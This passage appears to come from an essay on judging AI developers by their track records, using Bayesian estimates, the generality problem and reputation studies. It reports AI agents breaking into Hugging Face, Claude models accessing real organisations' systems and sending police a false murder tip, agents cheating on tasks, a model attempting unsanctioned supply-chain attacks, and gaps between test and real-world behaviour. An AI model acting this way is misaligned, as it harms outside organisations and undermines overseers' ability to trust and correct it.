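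Even a perfect record can be consistent with a substantial fault rate. If 14 per cent of a developer's releases were faulty in the long run, it would still have about a one in twenty chance of producing twenty clean releases in a row, so such a record rules out only fault rates above about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. By the same method, the hospital's developer, with its two failures, could have a fault rate as high as 28 per cent. Splitting the record by type of product would leave fewer releases to count and widen the range further.

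A developer would need about 300 clean releases in a row to rule out a fault rate above 1 per cent, for the same reason that the radiologist needed 300 correct labels. At four releases a year, that would take 75 years, and almost none of the people who made the first release would still be there for the last. The radiologist can check 300 X-rays in a few afternoons. So a hospital that needs to be sure serious faults are rare will have to get most of its evidence from checking the product itself.

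### Adding a test to the record

Suppose the group has a test that sound models pass 95 per cent of the time and faulty ones pass 30 per cent of the time. If the new model passes, the probability that it is sound is:

(0.864 × 0.95) / (0.864 × 0.95 + 0.136 × 0.30) ≈ 0.95

For a model from an unknown developer, the group starts at 50 per cent, and one pass raises this to 76 per cent.

| What the group has seen | Developer with 18 sound out of 20 | Unknown developer |
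|---|---|---|
| No test | 86% | 50% |
| One pass | 95% | 76% |
| Two independent passes | 98% | 91% |
| One failure | 31% | 7% |

A model from an unknown developer that has passed a fairly ordinary test twice is less likely to be faulty than an untested model from the established developer. A single failure also outweighs the established developer's record. But the record still helps when the group can run only one test. After one pass, the chance that the model is faulty is 5 per cent if it comes from the established developer and 24 per cent if it comes from the unknown one.

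The second pass counts for this much only if it is independent of the first. Goldman makes the same point about experts who agree. If one expert repeats whatever another says, the second opinion adds nothing, because the follower would have agreed even if the claim were false. A second opinion adds something only if the second expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Suppose the hospital's model passes its first test because the X-rays came from the same hospital as its training data. It will probably pass a second test on X-rays from that hospital too. If faulty models that passed once pass again 80 per cent of the time, the second pass raises the unknown developer's figure only from 76 to 79 per cent.

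The assumed pass rates also matter. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it", where an eval is a test of a model. It adds that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built.

A model can also behave differently in a test and in use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, in safety tests and in similar real situations. The tests covered how the agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six did worse in the tests, although one might expect a model to behave better when it thinks someone is watching. Telling a model that it was in a test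 made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose improved its results if the description was correct and worsened them if it was not.

The hospital's image classifier can't detect whether it is being tested, so this problem doesn't arise for it. For an agent, the problem would change the figures in the table. If sound models passed only 70 per cent of the time and faulty ones still passed 30 per cent of the time, the established developer's model would have a 73 per cent chance of being sound after a failure, instead of 31 per cent.

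### Relying on a record too early

Goldman's main practical worry was that novices rarely have access to track records. Huang's *Track Records* describes a computer simulation in which even complete and correct records mislead people. Each simulated scientist sees one coin toss per round and estimates how often the coin lands heads. Some reason more accurately than others, and everyone can see how well everyone else's predictions have turned out.

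In one version, the scientists form their opinions from their own tosses alone. In another, they also move towards the opinions of those with the best records. Over 600 runs of 100 rounds each, following the best records made the scientists less accurate on average and made it harder to tell who was accurate. In the early rounds some scientists did well by luck, and others adopted their opinions. After that, everyone's opinions were so alike that the records of the better and worse scientists hardly differed.

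The scientists were much more accurate when they waited until after the fiftieth round to consult one another. Having half of them pick their advisers at random also helped, but less, because those scientists sometimes picked bad advisers.

Early luck is a problem for hospitals too. Among 100 developers whose releases are sound only half the time, about six will start with four sound releases out of four. A hospital that searches many short records for the best one is quite likely to find one of those six. The comparison with Huang's scientists is loose, because they were pooling opinions on a single question and hospitals are buying products. It is closest when hospitals stop running their own tests because a developer has a good name, since those tests would produce the evidence needed to correct an early mistake.

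### Faults that take years to appear

A record also changes as people learn more about old releases. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller examined the test sets of ten widely used datasets. They used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels, paid people to check them, and estimated that at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong on average. In ImageNet's validation set, 50,000 photographs that researchers had been using to compare image classifiers since 2012, nearly 6 per cent were wrong. Some old datasets had few errors, such as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from the 1990s, with about 15 wrong labels in a test set of 10,000.

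LAION-5B had a much more serious fault. In 2022 LAION, a German non-profit, released this list of links to 5.85 billion captioned images on the web, and other developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset contained links to child sexual abuse material, with more than 1,000 confirmed cases. He had compared the images with databases of known material, which child-protection organisations hold but ordinary users do not.

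LAION withdrew the dataset. In August 2024 it published a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, after working with child-protection organisations to remove 2,236 links. That is about one link in 2.6 million, so a random sample of practical size would probably have missed them all. The replacement protected later users but did not change the models that developers had already trained on the original.

LAION-5B would be hard to classify in an outcome record. LAION had warned that the dataset was uncurated and meant for research, so someone might count it as sound by the standard of what its developer claimed, though few buyers would. In early 2023, LAION's record included a very widely used dataset. A year later, it also included a grave fault in that dataset and evidence of how LAION responded.

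The group can make a rough allowance for such delays. Suppose the hospital's developer made four releases a year for five years, and that each year outsiders discover one in five of the faults that are still hidden. They will have found 20 per cent of the faults in releases that are one year old, 67 per cent of those in releases that are five years old, and about 46 per cent across all twenty releases. Two known faults would then suggest about four in total, which leaves sixteen sound releases instead of eighteen. The estimated chance that the next release is sound falls from 86 to 77 per cent.

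A simpler remedy is to count only the older releases, which people have had time to examine. But that makes the sample smaller, and the oldest releases may be the weakest evidence of how the developer works now.

### Failures left out of the count

Levy mentions the file-drawer effect as a problem for meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Studies that find nothing are hard to publish, so anyone who averages the published studies will usually overestimate how large an effect is. A list of a developer's releases can have similar gaps.

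The effect of leaving failures out of the record depends on whether the developer had released them. If the hospital's developer abandoned ten models because they failed its tests, leaving them out does not bias the estimate for the next release. The hospital will only receive released models, and the record covers those. But if the developer released six more datasets, found that they were faulty, and quietly removed them from its website, the true record is 18 out of 26, and the estimate drops to 19 out of 28, or 68 per cent.

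Abandoned models can still make a test result misleading. Suppose an unknown developer tests five versions of its model, which are either all sound or all faulty, and reports only that one passed. If the results are independent and the pass rates are those in the table, five faulty versions have an 83 per cent chance of producing at least one pass, and five sound versions are almost certain to produce one. The announcement should raise the group's confidence from 50 to about 55 per cent, whereas one pass at the first attempt would have raised it to 76.

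### Developers that mark their own work

Often the only people who have examined an artefact closely are the people who made it. They have an interest in the result, and Goldman recommends that novices take such interests into account. He cites research on new cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap could arise without dishonesty if companies were more willing to sponsor studies of drugs that already looked good, or left unfavourable studies unpublished. Whatever the cause, a reader who saw only the company studies would have an overly favourable picture.

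Developers of AI models assess themselves in a similar way. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the assessment with one review by its own staff and another by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Readers can therefore see whether the reviewers agreed, which a rating alone would not show.

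An honest developer can still misjudge its work if it checks that work against its own labels. Suppose it tests the hospital's model against labels from its own labelling software, and the model was trained on labels from the same software. If the software misses enlarged hearts, the model's answers will match the labels on the hearts both have missed, and the developer will in good faith record another success.

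The philosopher Jonathan Vogel used a case with this structure in *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000). Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge reads, without ever having found out whether it works. Each time she looks, she notes the reading and the amount of fuel in the tank, but she knows of no way to check the fuel except the gauge. The two always match, so she concludes that the gauge is reliable. She has plainly learned nothing about its reliability. Yet if the gauge does happen to be reliable, a simple reliabilist seems committed to saying that she has, because her beliefs about the fuel and about the readings both come from reliable sources, and generalising from many cases is normally a good way to reason.

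William Alston, whose view of reliability Durán adopts, discussed this kind of circularity in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). People who defend the reliability of their senses by pointing to past successes have to use their senses to establish those successes. Alston thought they could still be justified in the conclusion if their senses were in fact reliable. But he recognised that someone who consulted a crystal ball could make the same sort of argument, so it does not help anyone tell reliable sources from unreliable ones.

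Stewart Cohen argued in *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002) that the problem extends beyond reliabilism to any theory that lets people learn from a source before they know it is reliable. Such a theory makes it too easy to find out that the source is reliable. But if people had to establish a source's reliability first, they would need another source to check it, and then another to check that one.

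A test of the hospital's model can change the group's confidence only if sound and faulty models pass it at different rates. If both pass 95 per cent of the time because the developer's software marks its own mistakes as correct, a pass leaves the probability at 86 per cent. A reliabilist can make much the same reply to Vogel. A gauge checked against itself passes whether or not it works, so the check is not a reliable way to form beliefs about gauges, even when the gauge in question works.

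The developer can avoid the circularity without bringing in outsiders. It could compare the model's results with echocardiograms, or with the readings of radiologists who have not seen the software's labels. But an outsider who used the developer's labels would repeat the developer's mistakes. So when the group asks how the developer knows that eighteen releases were sound, it should ask what they were compared with as well as who compared them.

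### How much a developer discloses

A record of published faults depends partly on how many faults the developer publishes. Suppose an open developer publishes 90 per cent of its faults and a secretive one publishes 20 per cent. The open developer has reported nine and the secretive one four. Their likely totals are:

- open developer: 9 / 0.90 = 10 faults
- secretive developer: 4 / 0.20 = 20 faults

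A hospital that compared the published figures would choose the developer with twice as many faults.

Outsiders usually don't know a developer's disclosure rate, but they can estimate it by checking how many of the faults they find were already on the developer's list. If they independently find ten faults and the developer had published nine of them, its disclosure rate is probably around 90 per cent. Ecologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking some and seeing how many of the marked ones turn up in a second catch. The estimate will be too high if the same faults are easy for everyone to find, because the faults that both parties overlook are missing from both lists.

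A low disclosure rate can also have different causes. One developer might find half of its faults and publish 40 per cent of those, while another finds only a fifth but publishes them all. Both disclose 20 per cent of their faults. The hospital has reason to doubt the first developer's honesty, while the second developer needs better monitoring.

### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share models and datasets. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data had been affected. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so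 publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI published within about a day of learning what had happened, but its monitoring had missed an attack that lasted several days. If Hugging Face had not noticed the attack either, it might have stayed out of OpenAI's record for much longer.

A developer may disclose an incident without saying how large it was. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that an outside review found about 700 agents had taken part, when people had previously believed there were only one or two. OpenAI's own report, published the same day, gave no number, though the company confirmed the reviewers' figure.

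For the review, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to Forlini, OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, although the activity that led to the break-in had begun in May. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

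OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to look for similar incidents of its own. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The two organisations Anthropic had reached had not noticed the access. Before the search, Anthropic had no such incidents on its record because it hadn't looked for them.

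The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 that Anthropic examined. This rate is more useful than a bare count because readers can see how much Anthropic searched. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a much larger search later brought the total to four. Finding only one more case after so much more searching is mildly reassuring.

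But a search finds only the kinds of fault it covers. On 18 July, five days before Anthropic began its first search, one of its models sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder during a test involving randomly selected websites. The search covered only cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers a wider range of behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and getting around restrictions on data. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. It withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

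The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, after 72 days, and told the police on 7 October, nine days later. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, though nine days is a long time to wait to tell police that they have received false evidence. The police system had marked the tip as spam, so if Anthropic had not reported it, probably nobody else would have counted it in the company's record.

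These incidents all happened during tests, so they belong mainly to the companies' conduct records, and a hospital could not use them to estimate how often a released model is faulty. Comparing the number of incidents each company reported in July would not help either. Anthropic reported three and OpenAI one, but OpenAI's involved hundreds of agents and lasted days.

The two cases offer weak evidence about disclosure. An outsider was first to disclose the break-in at Hugging Face, whereas Anthropic found its own July incidents before the affected organisations did. This suggests that Anthropic was disclosing a larger share of its faults that summer. But Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's announcement, and outsiders had found none of its incidents independently, so there was no second list to compare with its own.

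## Whether the new artefact comes from the same process

The estimate of 86 per cent is based on all twenty of the developer's releases counted together. Suppose the group now gets the full list. Fourteen of the releases were text datasets and six were medical-image datasets, some of them with a model trained on the data. All the text datasets were sound, so both failures were medical. Two of the six medical datasets were chest X-rays, and both were sound. The formula from the previous section, (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2), gives a different estimate depending on which releases the group counts.

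| Releases counted | Sound | Estimate for the next one |
|---|---|---|
| All releases | 18 of 20 | 86% |
| Text datasets | 14 of 14 | 94% |
| Medical-image datasets | 4 of 6 | 63% |
| Chest X-ray datasets | 2 of 2 | 75% |
| A kind the developer has never released | none | 50% |

The new dataset is at once a release by the developer, a medical-image dataset and a chest X-ray dataset, so three of these estimates apply to it. The group can't tell which one to use from Sameness, the premise that the new artefact comes from the same kind of process as the earlier ones.

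### The generality problem

Reliabilists face this difficulty with every belief they assess. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, describe Smith, who looks out of a window and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near the house. The events in Smith's eyes and brain that led to this belief happened only once, and something that happens once has no success rate. Reliabilists therefore have to assess a type of process, and Smith's process belongs to many types, including forming a belief by sight, judging a tree by its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction. People generally do the last of these badly, though here the obstruction is a pane of glass. Until reliabilists say which type matters, their theory does not settle whether Smith's belief is justified.

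Making the new dataset was also a single event. The generality problem remains even if we treat reliability as a propensity, as Durán does. Conee and Feldman point out that it arises whether reliability depends on how often a process has succeeded or on how often it would succeed.

They set three conditions for a solution: it must follow a general principle, give plausible verdicts, and explain justification by reliability without bringing in another standard unannounced. To illustrate the first condition, they imagine someone who claims that "the suitable type" of horse wins every race, but decides what made a horse suitable only after seeing which one won. A salesperson who quotes eighteen out of twenty to hospitals and fourteen out of fourteen to publishers does something similar. The third condition rules out sorting beliefs by whether they are based on adequate evidence. The hospital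 would be making the same kind of mistake if it counted only "releases that the developer made properly". Those releases would probably have an excellent record, but the hospital would have to inspect the new dataset to know whether it was one of them.

Conee and Feldman reject every solution they consider. Everyday categories such as "a quick glance" are too broad, because a glance can justify believing that there is a tree in the garden but not that it has a particular number of leaves. "Medical-image dataset" is also too broad, because a labelling method that works well for broken arms may be poor at finding small tumours.

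William Alston hoped that psychology would identify the one process actually at work. Conee and Feldman reply that when a pan of water boils at sea level, it is also accurate to say that water is boiling, or that a liquid is boiling. In the same way, a developer may be running the third version of its labelling program, labelling images by computer, and labelling images, all at once.

Including every causal detail would identify a single type, but that type would be too narrow. In one of their examples, Jones thinks that nine is the magic number for elms. He counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine and concludes that the leaf is from an elm. Only elm leaves happen to have that number of notches, so the fully detailed process always gives the right answer, and Jones would count as justified despite his superstition. If the group described how the new dataset was made in that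 much detail, the class would contain only that dataset. Its success rate would be either 0 or 100 per cent, and the group is trying to find out which.

Mark Heller proposes that context picks out the type of process. If someone lists three ways of starting an old car, jump-starts it and says "that process is reliable", everybody knows they mean jump-starting. Conee and Feldman answer that most conversations supply no such list, and that speakers can be wrong about the process. For example, Jones may think Smith identified a bird from a brief glimpse in poor light when she recognised its song. Context helps the hospital group more than this because the group has a definite use for the X-rays in mind, but it cannot learn from that use how the developer labelled them.

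Juan Comesaña later proposed identifying the process by what the believer bases the belief on. Matheson (2015), in *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?*, argues that this fails to solve the problem and gives reliabilism some new wrong verdicts. Even if the proposal worked, it would not settle the hospital's question, because the group could base its belief on either the overall record or the medical record and wants to know which it should use.

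Conee and Feldman conclude that process reliabilism looks hopeless. But a hospital cannot avoid the problem by choosing another theory. Bishop (2010), in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem*, argues that a form of the problem arises whenever people justify a belief by citing the reliability of the method behind it. Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, disputes that every theory of justification needs a solution. Even if Conee is right, the hospital group is citing a success rate, so it needs a reason for choosing that rate over the others. This makes Sameness more demanding than it was as first stated, when it only had to be true, because a group that defends its belief by citing the record needs some evidence that the record is the relevant one.

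### Choosing which releases to count

A reference class is the set of past cases from which statisticians take a rate. Conee and Feldman compare choosing a process type with choosing a reference class for a probability. The hospital's version of the problem is easier in one respect, because a reliabilist theory needs a rule that covers every belief, while the group needs only a sensible estimate for one purchase and can consider several classes before making it.

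The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. The narrowest class in the table for the new dataset is chest X-rays, but two releases are too few for reliable statistics, and the six medical datasets are not many either. If the two faults had fallen on the twenty releases at random, the chance of both landing among the medical datasets would have been 8 per cent (6/20 × 5/19). The medical record may therefore look worse than the text record through bad luck.

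The risk of being misled grows if the group looks for patterns. If it tries ten unrelated ways of picking out six releases, such as those published in spring or those with the longest documentation, there is a better than even chance that at least one set will contain both faults.

This is a problem for another rule, which is to keep dividing a class as long as the divisions change the success rate. James Beebe proposed a solution to the generality problem along these lines in 2004. But some further feature nearly always separates successes from failures, even if it is only the first letter of a dataset's name. A group that followed the rule strictly would end up with classes that were entirely sound or entirely faulty, and would not know which one the new dataset belonged to.

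A better way to divide the record is by features that could have caused the faults. Suppose software labelled three of the six medical datasets by reading doctors' reports, radiologists labelled the other three by hand, and both faulty datasets were among those the software labelled. The estimated chance that another dataset is sound is then 40 per cent if software labelled it, since one of those three was sound, and 80 per cent if radiologists did, since all three of theirs were. These classes are even smaller than the medical class, but the difference is worth taking seriously because such software misses whatever the doctors did not write down.

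Still, people can think up a cause for almost any pattern once they have seen it, so the group should ask whether it would have expected the difference before learning which datasets had failed. It would probably have worried about labels taken from reports, but not about datasets published in spring.

According to the developer's documentation, two radiologists read every image in the new dataset. The estimate is 80 per cent if this is true and 40 per cent if software did the labelling. The group therefore has to take the developer's word about how it made the dataset to know which part of the record applies. If a developer misdescribes its methods, its record is useless to buyers, even if every release on the list is real.

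A buyer often knows only what a product is for and when it came out. It can then be reasonable to use a reference class based on those facts, and two hospitals that know different things can reasonably reach different estimates. But using the 86 per cent figure is harder to defend if the buyer could have found out by email how the developer labelled the images.

The group also need not choose between counting the text datasets in full and ignoring them. They are some evidence of how carefully the developer works in general. If the group counts each text release as a quarter of a medical one, it adds 3.5 successes to the medical record, and the estimate is:

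(4 + 3.5 + 1) / (6 + 3.5 + 2) = 8.5 / 11.5 ≈ 0.74

The estimate would be 63 per cent at a weight of zero and 86 per cent at full weight. The weight of a quarter is a judgement about how much of the work is common to text and X-rays. It isn't derived from a principle, but stating it lets anyone who thinks it too generous change it. The same approach helps with a wholly new kind of artefact, such as the developer's first dataset of heart sounds. The table's figure of 50 per cent is based on the assumption that none of the developer's earlier work is relevant. If each of the twenty earlier releases counts for a quarter, the estimate is 79 per cent.

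### Changes in how the work is done

A developer can change its process while still making the same type of product. The new images may come from small clinics with portable machines, whereas the earlier ones came from teaching hospitals. A change in the size of a dataset also often forces the developer to change its method. One radiologist can read 5,000 X-rays in about a week, but would need about ten months to read 200,000. A developer that has always labelled small collections by hand will have to hire many more readers for a large one, or use software to label most of the images.

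Before training a network, developers choose settings such as the number of layers. Durán observes that the best settings depend on the data and the task, and that settings suited to one algorithm usually do not suit another. A developer that tuned its last model well therefore has to redo much of that work for the next.

Deadlines can change the process even when the staff and the written procedures stay the same. If the developer has promised a release for a June conference and the labelling finishes late, the final checks are the easiest thing to cut. The documentation may still accurately describe the procedure the developer normally follows.

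Some changes are improvements, as when a developer replaces the software that caused its failures. A hospital wants a developer that learns from its mistakes, but the more the developer changes in response, the less its earlier outcomes show about its next release. The group can give less weight to the old failures if it knows what caused them and has evidence that the replacement works. The developer's announcement that it has fixed the problem is weaker evidence, since developers whose repairs failed will often have made the same announcement.

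A product's past success may also not carry over to a new setting, even if the product stays the same. The standard example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which often disagreed with clinicians in South Korea and Denmark. These disagreements do not prove that its advice was medically wrong, because countries have different guidelines and pay for different drugs. But a hospital has little use for a recommendation it cannot carry out, and the program's successes in the United States could not have revealed this problem.

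The hospital's own model could become much less useful without becoming less accurate. In the earlier example, one patient in ten had an enlarged heart, and 68 per cent of the model's flags were correct. Suppose the hospital now uses the model, still 95 per cent accurate, to screen 2,000 healthy volunteers, of whom one in a hundred has an enlarged heart. The model flags 19 of the 20 enlarged hearts and 99 of the 1,980 normal ones, so only 16 per cent of its flags are correct. Even if all of a developer's models have worked well on cardiology wards, that record is no evidence of how useful their flags will be in screening.

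### When is it still the same developer?

Suppose a larger company buys the hospital's developer and keeps its name. The eight people who ran the labelling then leave and start their own firm. Both businesses could claim the record of eighteen out of twenty.

The record helps predict the next release from whichever business now has what made the earlier datasets good. If they were good because those eight people had unusual skill, the record is mostly evidence about their new firm, even though it has not released anything. If they were good because of a detailed written procedure, a well-tested program and long-standing contracts with radiologists, the old company may do just as well without the eight. The group could ask both businesses who will label the images, check the labels and have the power to stop a release.

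If someone discovers a fault in a three-year-old dataset, the hospital will normally take it up with the company that sold it, even if everyone who worked on it has left. The company may therefore be the same developer when it comes to accountability for old promises, but not when it comes to predicting new releases. On Clark's view, organisations can be trustworthy because they have a shared structure for making decisions. This suggests that if the new owner lets its sales department decide when a dataset is ready, the developer has changed in a way that matters, even if every labeller stays.

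Most change is slower than a takeover. If a fifth of the staff leave each year, only a third of those who worked on the earliest releases will remain after five years. The group could weight each release by the share of its makers who are still there. With four releases a year for five years, the twenty releases would then count as about eleven. The estimate for the next release would be 87 per cent if both failures came in the first year, and 80 per cent if both came in the last. This method assumes that skill leaves with people, so it is too pessimistic about a developer that trains new staff well. It also gives the most weight to the newest releases, whose faults have had the least time to be found.

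A large company's name can cover several developers. One team may make medical datasets and another chatbots, with different managers and different standards for release. Counting their products as a single track record is reasonable only if the teams share something that affects quality, such as a safety department that can block releases from either.

### How alike are one developer's models?

Researchers have measured how much a model's performance depends on who made it. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and explained each score as a sum of four parts:

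score = computing power used in training + period of release + developer + remainder

Scores are in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The developer part is what a company's models have in common after accounting for computing power and date, and the remainder is specific to each model. Across all 809 models, the developer accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in scores and the remainder for 47 per cent. Among subsets of models from the major companies, the developer's share was as high as 34 per cent, and the remainder's was between 32 and 39 per cent.

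So the developer matters, but models from the same developer can still differ widely in efficiency. After allowing for developer and date, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile used computing power 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. By their formula, if a model at the 10th percentile scored 50 per cent, one at the 90th with the same developer, date and computing power would score about 78 per cent.

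Some of the remainder may come from developers changing over time. The study gives each company a single fixed effect, so if a company improved its methods faster than its rivals, the improvement would count as a peculiarity of its later models. The remainder therefore mixes chance differences between models with lasting changes in how a company works, and both threaten Sameness. For the most capable models in the study, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance to computing power, so a good record among such models may partly reflect how much money a developer had for computers. The study is also about capability, and a developer could be consistent in that but not in how safe or honest its models are.

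Evidence about safety is much thinner. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by a company that tests AI models, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that was supposed to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The rates for eight named models from three developers differ widely:

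| Developer | Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Google's highest rate is nearly eight times its lowest, so an average would not describe any of its three models well. Differences between the three companies' averages account for about 41 per cent of the variation in the table, but much of that could be due to chance, since randomly shuffling the same eight figures among the companies would produce about 29 per cent on average. Leaving out Gemini 3.8 Flash raises the companies' share to 55 per cent, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Because removing one model changes the result this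 much, the result cannot support a precise claim about how much developers differ.

The ranking is better evidence that the developer matters. Gray Swan tested twenty models, and Faisal reports that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven that cheated least. Given the other models Faisal mentions, at most eleven of the twenty can be theirs. Even with eleven, they would take the first seven places only about once in 235 times if the order had nothing to do with the developer.

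But that calculation treats the seven models as independent, which they probably are not. Gray Swan dates both GPT-6.2 models to 17 November 2026, and models that a company releases together may share much of their data and training. If these two do, they would resemble each other because they come from nearly the same process, and their similarity would show little about the company's next generation.

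Successive models can differ a great deal. On Gray Swan's test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. Results from 25 scenarios are uncertain, but even the top of Faisal's range for Opus 5.5, 7.8 per cent, is well below Opus 5's 14.1 per cent. A buyer who relied on Opus 5's result would have expected far too much cheating from Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2's result would have led to an accurate prediction, because its rate was the same as Opus 5.5's.

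A newer model can behave worse than its predecessors. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises before the model's public release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so the result shows what the model would attempt rather than how often an attack would get through in ordinary use. Someone who judged GPT-6 Astra by the earlier models' record would still have been too optimistic about what it would attempt.

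A developer's track record can also differ by kind of fault. Google's newest models cheated more often than the newest ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Faisal reports that they were among the best at resisting hidden instructions planted in the material an agent reads. They did not do as well on every other test. When Gray Swan tried to get help with chemical weapons, a single attempt got past the safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon 5.7 per cent of the time, compared with 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

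A single reliability figure for Google or OpenAI would hide all of this. A buyer who wants to know whether an agent will cheat should look at the developer's record on cheating, and give the most weight to models released at about the same time as the agent. Even the record of those models can mislead, since Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon came out within a week of each other and one cheated more than twice as often as the other.

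## Reputation: how it is used, what it rewards and how it is abused

Deciding which of a developer's releases should count toward its track record takes time and information, so buyers often rely on the developer's reputation instead. A good reputation does not necessarily reflect a good track record, but it can make a developer more careful, because it is worth money and the developer can lose it.

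### How people choose models and datasets

In *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023), Jiang, Synovic and colleagues interviewed 12 engineers who use models from the sharing platform Hugging Face. The engineers commonly picked models from leading technology companies such as Google and Meta, partly because they believed these companies cleaned their data carefully. Most also considered popularity, and one said that a model with many downloads "could be a good start point to try". But they usually then downloaded a few candidates, adapted them to the task and compared their test results. Nine complained that models often did not perform as their makers claimed. All 12 had published models of their own, so less experienced users may do less testing.

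Using a developer's name to draw up a shortlist is sensible if the buyer then tests what is on it. Popularity alone is a poor guide. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports, as a warning to users, that a model for judging whether a text is positive or negative ranked 12th for popularity but 266th for performance on an easy test. The model's name suggests it was built for German, so the test may not have suited it, but someone sorting by popularity would still have found it near the top.

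*Learning From the Best* (2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face and found that the popular ones consistently had longer model cards, more code examples and more links to research papers and code. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) also found a strong correlation between popularity and documentation quality. Good documentation may attract users, or developers with many users may write more of it. Neither explanation implies that the models work better, and *Model Hubs and Beyond* describes a model with detailed documentation that did not consistently outperform models with less. The correlation also has exceptions. Jiang and colleagues found that the ninth most downloaded model on the platform had no model card.

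Researchers' choice of datasets is also concentrated on a few institutions. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) used an online catalogue of machine-learning papers to trace 43,140 uses of 1,933 datasets. They credited each dataset to the institution of the last author on the paper that introduced it. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the uses.

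That doesn't show that researchers chose these datasets because of who made them. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need to test their methods on the same data to compare them. Large datasets are also expensive to make, and few institutions have access to things like medical records. But Koch and colleagues suspect that a dataset's popularity also attracts more users, because researchers gain credit for doing well on a famous dataset even when a more obscure one would suit their problem better.

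### What a famous name does to judgement

An experiment can separate the effect of a name from the quality of the work by showing people the same work under different names. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) did this with a real finance paper by two authors at the same university. Vernon Smith was a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper. The main comparison covers 313 reviewers who agreed to review it before they saw any author's name.

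| Name on the paper | Reviews | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |

Seeing Smith's name made the reviewers more likely to agree that the data supported the conclusions, though the data and conclusions were the same for everyone. One could defend the reviewers on the grounds that Smith's earlier work is some evidence about the quality of his later work, but they had the paper itself in front of them.

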